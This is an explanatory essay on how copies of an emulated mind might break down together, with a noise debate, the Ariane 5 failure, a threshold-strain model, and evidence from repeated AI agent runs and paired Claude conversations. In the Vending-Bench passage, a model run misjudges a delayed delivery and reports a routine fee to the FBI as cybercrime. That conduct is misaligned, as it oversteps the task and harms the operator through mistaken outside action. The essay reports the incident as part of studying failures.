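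Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, objects that the brain's noise may be too erratic for this approach. He cites evidence that it is 1/f noise, which has large, slow drifts. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he calls such randomness "wild" because extreme events happen much more often than a bell curve would predict, and each event can affect later ones at unpredictable intervals. If a person and a perfect emulation of that person both had such noise, their identities might "veer off wildly", and the attempt to emulate one person might produce someone else.

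He compares the brain to a slot machine. An exact copy of the machine would produce the same sequence of wins and losses, so anyone watching the copy could predict the original's results. But a slot machine is meant to be unpredictable, so a copy with its own unpredictable sequence might be more faithful to how the machine is meant to work. Similarly, an emulation with its own realistic noise would be true to how the brain works but might not remain the same person.

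One reply is that noise already has this effect on everyone. A person's brain this month depends on many random events since last month, any of which could have gone differently. If noise is a normal part of thinking, an emulation's own noise would make it differ from the original no more than people differ from their recent selves. Few would say that a month of synaptic noise turns someone into a different person.

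The long-term personality studies support the reply, because people's scores in one year closely predict their scores in the next, despite the neural noise and experience in between. An average correlation could still hide rare, drastic changes.

Wild noise is also less of an obstacle for a programmer than Shores suggests. A program can approximate 1/f noise by adding several random numbers, one of which changes at every step, another every ten steps, another every hundred, and so on. It can also make extreme events as frequent as the modeller wants. If the operator gives two copies the same seed, even the wildest fluctuation will happen to both at the same moment. Shores's objection applies to a brain and its emulation, or to two copies with different seeds, but it does not show that two copies must diverge.

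### Different work, different inputs

Engineers could probably keep two emulations identical for a long time, but an operator would rarely have a reason to. Two emulations of a translator, kept identical, would translate a contract into the same words, so the second would add no new work. The second could help detect computing errors or take over if the first one's machine failed, but it would not protect against a breakdown that came from the mind itself.

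If the copies only need to share an experience, one mind can have the experience before it is copied. Suppose a firm wants a thousand translators who have all taken the same morning course in contract law. It can put one translator through the course and copy her at noon. The results are identical to those of putting a thousand copies through the course in lockstep, and this method uses a thousandth of the computing time.

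The firm needs a thousand running copies only when they have different work to do. Each copy then opens a different contract, so the input I differs between copies, and they begin to diverge with the first sentence they read, even on perfect hardware. Matching seeds, corrected memory and a fixed order of addition guarantee identical runs only while the inputs match.

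## How close together the breakdowns of copies would fall

When copies break down depends less on how soon they diverge than on what causes the breakdown. Copies in exact lockstep would all break down at the same step of the simulation. A thousand copies of a translator who have each read different contracts will have diverged, but they could still break down in the same week if a single event is too much for all of them. If each copy instead wears out gradually, under strain that varies between copies, the breakdowns could be spread over months or years.

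### Copies in lockstep

Copies in lockstep can break down at different moments in real time. An operator could run a second copy an hour behind the first and feed it the first copy's recorded inputs. If the first copy broke down, the operator would have an hour to pause the second and change something, such as its workload.

Keeping a copy an hour behind would help if a particular sentence or image set off the breakdown. If the breakdown had been building for months, that copy would be in almost the same condition, and the operator would have to go back to a much older saved state.

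### A shared shock: the first Ariane 5 flight

Two machines can fail at almost the same time but not at the same instant, as the guidance units of the European rocket Ariane 5 did on its first flight in June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. One measured direction and movement for the rocket's computer, while the other ran alongside as a backup. Both shut down about 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the backup one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the findings, calls the failures simultaneous.

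Both units were still running a routine that aligned their sensors before lift-off. Engineers had kept it from the earlier Ariane 4, and it served no purpose once the rocket was flying. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The program had no protection against this error, and the units were designed to shut down after any error. The rocket's computer then interpreted the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

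The units stopped in different cycles, so their states did not match exactly. But they were measuring the same flight, and its speed pushed both past the same limit. Any small differences between them affected only which cycle each one failed in.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised a culture of planning only for random hardware faults. A backup protects well against these faults because two healthy units are unlikely to fail separately at the same time. It does not protect against a design error that both units contain. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation. Restarting a unit in flight would not have saved the rocket, because the unit could not have determined its orientation again.

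Copied minds could have the same problem. Suppose a thousand copies of the translator have worked for different clients for five years, and one morning they all learn that the firm will delete them on Friday. Their memories and moods differ, but those differences will hardly matter if the news is far worse than any of them can bear. If it is only just bad enough to break an average copy, some will break down and others will cope. How many break down depends on how large the shock is compared with the differences between the copies.

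### A model of gradual strain

Engineers and medical statisticians often treat failure as the moment when a randomly changing quantity first reaches a limit. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review such models, which researchers have applied to machines, cancer and industrial strikes. In the strike model, the quantity is the gap between what management and workers want, and the strike ends when that gap reaches zero.

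For a copied mind, let the quantity be accumulated strain, which starts at zero and causes a breakdown when it reaches a limit a. After t years, the strain is

X(t) = v·t + s·W(t)

Here v is the average increase per year. W(t) is a random walk that is separate for each copy and typically reaches a size of √t after t years, so s is the typical size of the random part after one year. *On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), a cosmology paper that uses the same distribution of waiting times, gives formulas for its mean and variance. In this notation they are

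mean time to breakdown = a/v

variance = a·s²/v³

The mean is the distance to the limit divided by the speed, or a/v years. The variance arises because the copies' strain differs by about s·√(a/v) after that time. A copy that is behind by this amount needs that distance divided by v, or √(a·s²/v³) years, to catch up. This is the standard deviation, so the variance is a·s²/v³.

If a = 1 and v = 0.1 a year, the average copy breaks down after 10 years. These values are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured strain in an emulation or knows whether a single number could describe it. The standard deviation of the breakdown times is about 3.2 years if s = 0.1 and about 4 months if s = 0.01.

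The difference matters to an operator who hopes to use the first breakdown as a warning. Among a thousand copies with s = 0.1, the first would typically break down after about 3.7 years and half would have broken down after 9.5, which would give the operator almost six years to act. With s = 0.01, the first would break down after about 9 years, and half would have broken down only a year later.

Harsher conditions would also bring the failures closer together. If the strain rose ten times as fast, at v = 1 a year, copies with s = 0.1 would last one year on average, with a standard deviation of about five weeks. The standard deviation would fall from 32% of the average lifetime to 10%, because the random part would have less time to build up.

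### Adding a shock to the model

Now suppose that an event in year 5 suddenly raises every copy's strain by 0.4, which breaks any copy whose strain was already above 0.6. Just before the event, the average strain is 0.5 and its standard deviation is s·√5, which is 0.22 for the varied copies (s = 0.1) and 0.022 for the similar ones (s = 0.01). The event therefore breaks many of the varied copies, for which 0.6 is less than half a standard deviation above average, but almost none of the similar ones, for which it is more than four standard deviations above average.

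| Jump in year 5 | Varied copies broken | Similar copies broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 33% | about 4 in a million |
| 0.6 | about 67% | all but about 4 in a million |

The varied figures include the roughly 2% of copies that would already have broken down before the shock.

Similar copies are therefore more likely to survive or break down together. If a shock is slightly too small to break the average copy, the whole group survives, but a slightly larger shock breaks them all. A firm that needs at least some of its translators to survive would prefer varied copies, while one that needs more than nine-tenths of them might prefer similar copies if it were confident that no large shock would come.

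Copies that survive the shock can still break down early because of it. After a jump of 0.4, the similar copies have an average strain of 0.9. They would all seem to have coped, but would break down around year 6, four years early, with a standard deviation of about three months. The varied copies that survived would last about another 2.2 years on average, because the ones with the most strain would already be gone.

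News of one copy's breakdown could be a shock that spreads distress to the others. Hanson's *Help Me Imagine* describes a similar effect on the spouse of someone who stays late at a party. The spouse does not mind at first, but might become angry on learning that most other copies of the spouse were angry about the same thing.

Suppose that when the first of a thousand copies breaks down, the news adds 0.1 to the strain of all the others. In the varied group, the first breakdown comes after about 3.7 years, when most copies are far from the limit, and the news pushes only about three more past it. In the similar group, it comes after about 9 years, when the average strain is already 0.9, and the news pushes about half of them past the limit at once. The operator would then have no time to act on the first failure. It might be safer to keep the news from the other copies until their workload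 had been reduced, but this would deceive them about a danger they all faced.

### Which inputs are unknown

The value of s depends on how much of the random activity in each copy, and of the different experiences that follow from it, has a lasting effect on strain, rather than on how fast the copies' spikes diverge. If most of this variation averages out, as random changes across many synapses might, s could be small even though the copies' brain activity was unrelated.

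Only the random variation that differs between copies spreads out their failures. Suppose that copies share most of their ups and downs, such as busy seasons at the firm, and that this shared part has a size of 0.1, while each copy's own part has a size of 0.01. Nobody could predict when the breakdowns would happen to within less than about three years. But once one of two copies had broken down, the other would follow about four months later on average. An operator who had seen very unpredictable failures in the past could therefore wrongly conclude that future ones would be scattered.

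The copies might also differ in their rate v. One may have a harder job or have become more anxious over the years, as long-term studies of personality suggest could happen. If the copies' rates differ by about 10%, their times to breakdown also differ by about 10%, or a year in the example, which is more than the four months caused by random variation with s = 0.01. The limit a could also differ between copies, with a similar effect.

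The model also assumes that strain accumulates, although people usually recover from stress to some extent. Lee and Whitmore describe a version in which the quantity tends to drift back towards a fixed level. If that level is far below the limit, a copy breaks down only after an unusual run of bad luck, which is about equally likely in any year. The standard deviation of the breakdown times would then be about as large as the average time to breakdown.

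If recovery is strong enough to make strain fall on average, many copies may never break down. Lee and Whitmore give the chance that a quantity drifting away from its limit ever reaches it. For strain that falls by v a year, it is

exp(−2·a·v/s²)

With a = 1, v = 0.1 and s = 0.3, a population of copies could lose about 11% of its members, mostly early on, and keep the rest indefinitely.

The size and frequency of shocks are also unknown, as is the number of different weaknesses a mind has. If an emulation could break down from loneliness, boredom or a software fault, each copy would fail from whichever became severe enough first, so two copies might fail for different reasons.

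### Repeated runs of AI agents

Running one AI model many times on the same task gives some evidence about how machines with a shared weakness fail. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business. They had to order goods by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each model made five runs from the same starting position, though the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases could vary.

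The models are now old, but their failures show that a shared weakness can cause breakdowns at very different times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most successful model, sold an average of 1,560 items per run and kept selling for an average of 102 simulated days, but one run ended after about 18 days with no sales. In that run, the model tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived, decided the business had collapsed, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

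Most failures, across different models, began with the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed the goods had already arrived, although they might come later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the model often pursued an irrelevant explanation for the missing goods and rarely recovered.

Other runs failed close together. Four of the five runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash collapsed within a few days without selling anything, while the fifth did well. One would expect this if the most dangerous situation comes early in the task and the model usually handles it badly. Backlund and Petersson also checked whether models stopped selling when their limited memory filled up, which could have made runs fail at about the same time. Across nine models, the correlation between the average time when memory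 filled up and the average time when sales stopped was only 0.17.

Repeated runs also tend to fail on the same tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o handled requests from shoppers and succeeded on 61% of single attempts. If eight attempts at one task were independent, all eight would succeed about 2% of the time (0.61^8), but they did so 25% of the time, probably because some tasks were consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. A thousand copies of a mind could similarly all find some tasks easy, while most of them failed at a few others.

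Khanal and colleagues ran 10 newer models on 396 tasks, usually three times each with two different setups. They looked for "meltdowns", in which a model's use of its tools suddenly becomes disorganised. Up to 19% of the most capable models' runs contained a meltdown, apparently because these models attempted more ambitious plans. Repeated runs were again not independent, so the failure rate of a single run would not reliably predict how often several would fail together.

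### Conversations between two Claudes

Copies can also follow different paths to the same end. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and told them to talk about whatever they liked. Its 2025 system card for the model, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reports that in 90% to 100% of conversations the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely, and within 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank messages. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to reach from many starting points.

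In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the wording varied a great deal, but most of the conversations ended on similar themes. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of them, but one conversation contained it 2,725 times.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers the theory that a small bias builds up when a model keeps responding to its own output. If each reply is slightly more spiritual than the last, the change is invisible in one reply but very large after dozens. Conversations would end up in the same place because the bias always pushes in the same direction. In the strain model, a bias that all copies share would be the steady rise v, and differences in wording would be part of the random variation.

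Newer models also have typical end points, though usually less dramatic ones. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When both debaters were instances of the same model, the debates began alike but ended in a style typical of that model. The researchers repeated selected debates with three random seeds, and these ended in similar styles each time. When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual style, and some models influenced their partners much more than others.

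The surroundings affected the Claude conversations too. When the instances could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began. When Anthropic gave the model specific tasks or roles in automated tests, only about 13% of interactions reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. A shared tendency therefore did not always lead to the same outcome, and an operator might prevent copies from breaking down together by giving them rest, outside company or a way to stop.

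The conversations are only an analogy for copied minds. A language model is not an emulation of a brain. The spiritual state was also not a lasting breakdown, because the model's connections did not change during the conversations and a new conversation would start normally. Each pair of instances responded mainly to each other, whereas copies of a worker might rarely meet. Nobody knows whether a human mind would have a comparable end point under constant conditions.

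### Short-lived copies and copies reset to a saved state

How an operator uses the copies could matter as much as the minds themselves. Hanson's short-lived copies work for a day at most, so they would have almost no time to accumulate gradual strain or to diverge from each other. In the strain model, even copies with s = 0.1 would differ by only about 0.005 after one day, compared with 0.22 after five years. Almost any shared shock would therefore break all of these short-lived copies or none.

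Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes an even stricter routine. An operator would save an emulation regularly and identify the moment when it was rested, focused and most productive. For each short task, the operator would start a copy from that state and delete it when the task was done. Shulman suggests that billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force or a government. Replacing each one with a fresh copy of the same state after a short period of work would keep their values from drifting apart.

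A reset removes any strain built up since the state was saved, so it prevents breakdowns caused by years of overwork. It doesn't remove a weakness already in the saved state. If a certain kind of request makes the original break down, it will probably do the same to every replacement. Resetting also removes the differences that might have let some copies survive, so one bad choice of saved state could affect an entire army of copies.

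Restarting after a breakdown may repeat it, even if the new copy draws different random numbers. The chance of a repeat depends on the cause. Suppose a difficult phone call breaks a copy 30% of the time, depending on small chance events during the call. The chance that three copies in a row break down is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so restarting is a reasonable solution. If the call breaks the copy 99% of the time, three restarts will almost certainly fail, and the operator has to change the call or restart from a different state.

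Resetting a copy also erases whatever it learned. Hanson estimates that short-lived copies would cut costs by a factor of two or three but would lose the chance to learn from their tasks. For longer jobs, Shulman proposes saving a new state after the copy has studied the necessary information. That state would also contain any strain from the studying. Over many rounds, strain could build up in the saved state, and every copy made from it would start closer to the limit.

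An operator could look for such problems by testing a saved state before relying on it. Shulman imagines putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. Testing would work best for short-lived copies, since a test copy and a working copy would still be very similar at the end of an hour. But Shulman warns that competition could drive firms out of business if they refused to adopt a change to the emulation software that made workers more productive but also more likely to go insane. If firms adopted the change, many copies would acquire the same weakness at once.

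Selection by employers could also make the copies' failures fall closer together. Hanson expects employers to want workers whose productivity varies little, and he expects copies of only about 1,000 people to earn most wages. If employers chose minds that responded to stress very consistently, they would in effect be choosing a small s. A weakness in one of those people could then affect a noticeable share of the economy within a short period.

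### Subjective time and calendar time

An emulation might run much faster than a human brain. Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, so a copy would experience about 1,000 subjective years per calendar year. Strain from work would presumably build up in subjective time. In the example, the average copy would break down after 10 subjective years, which is less than four calendar days. The standard deviation of 3.2 subjective years would be about 28 calendar hours, and the one of 4 subjective months would be less than three calendar hours.

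Copies that run at different speeds can break down far apart in calendar time even if they wear out at the same rate in subjective time. Hanson expects speeds to fall into groups that differ by a factor of about eight. If two copies both broke down after 10 subjective years, one running at 1,000 times human speed would fail in about 3.7 days and one running at 125 times human speed in about 29 days. The slower copy's operator would have more than three weeks to learn from the first breakdown. Hanson also thinks that ems would watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs to learn what their own futures would probably hold.

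When a shock such as a power failure or a piece of public news occurs, fast copies will have lived through more subjective time than slow ones. If it came two days after copying, a fast copy might be about five and a half years into its work and a slow one about eight months. The same shock might make the fast copy break down but barely affect the slow one. Running copies at different speeds could therefore protect some of them, although fast and slow copies would find it hard to work together.

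Lee and Whitmore point out that wear is often better measured by use or exposure than by calendar time or age. A car wears out partly with its mileage, and a study of railway workers weighted each type of job by how much diesel exhaust the workers breathed. With an ideal measure of exposure, they write, decline would be steady, with little random variation. For copied minds, the right measure might be hours of monotonous work or the number of hostile phone calls. Breakdowns that looked scattered by date could then fall at nearly the same exposure, and an operator could tell which copies were likely to break down next.

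Some decline may come with subjective age. Hanson expects ems to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, because a mind gradually adapts to particular circumstances and finds it harder to change. At 1,000 times human speed, 300 subjective years pass in less than four months. Copies that started together and ran at the same speed might all need replacing at around the same time, even if none had broken down.

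At such speeds, a human operator could easily miss the first warning. In the example with similar copies, the subjective year between the first breakdown and the loss of half the group lasts less than nine hours, about one night. An automatic system could pause all the other copies as soon as one failed. This would give people as long as they needed to investigate, but the firm would have no translators in the meantime.
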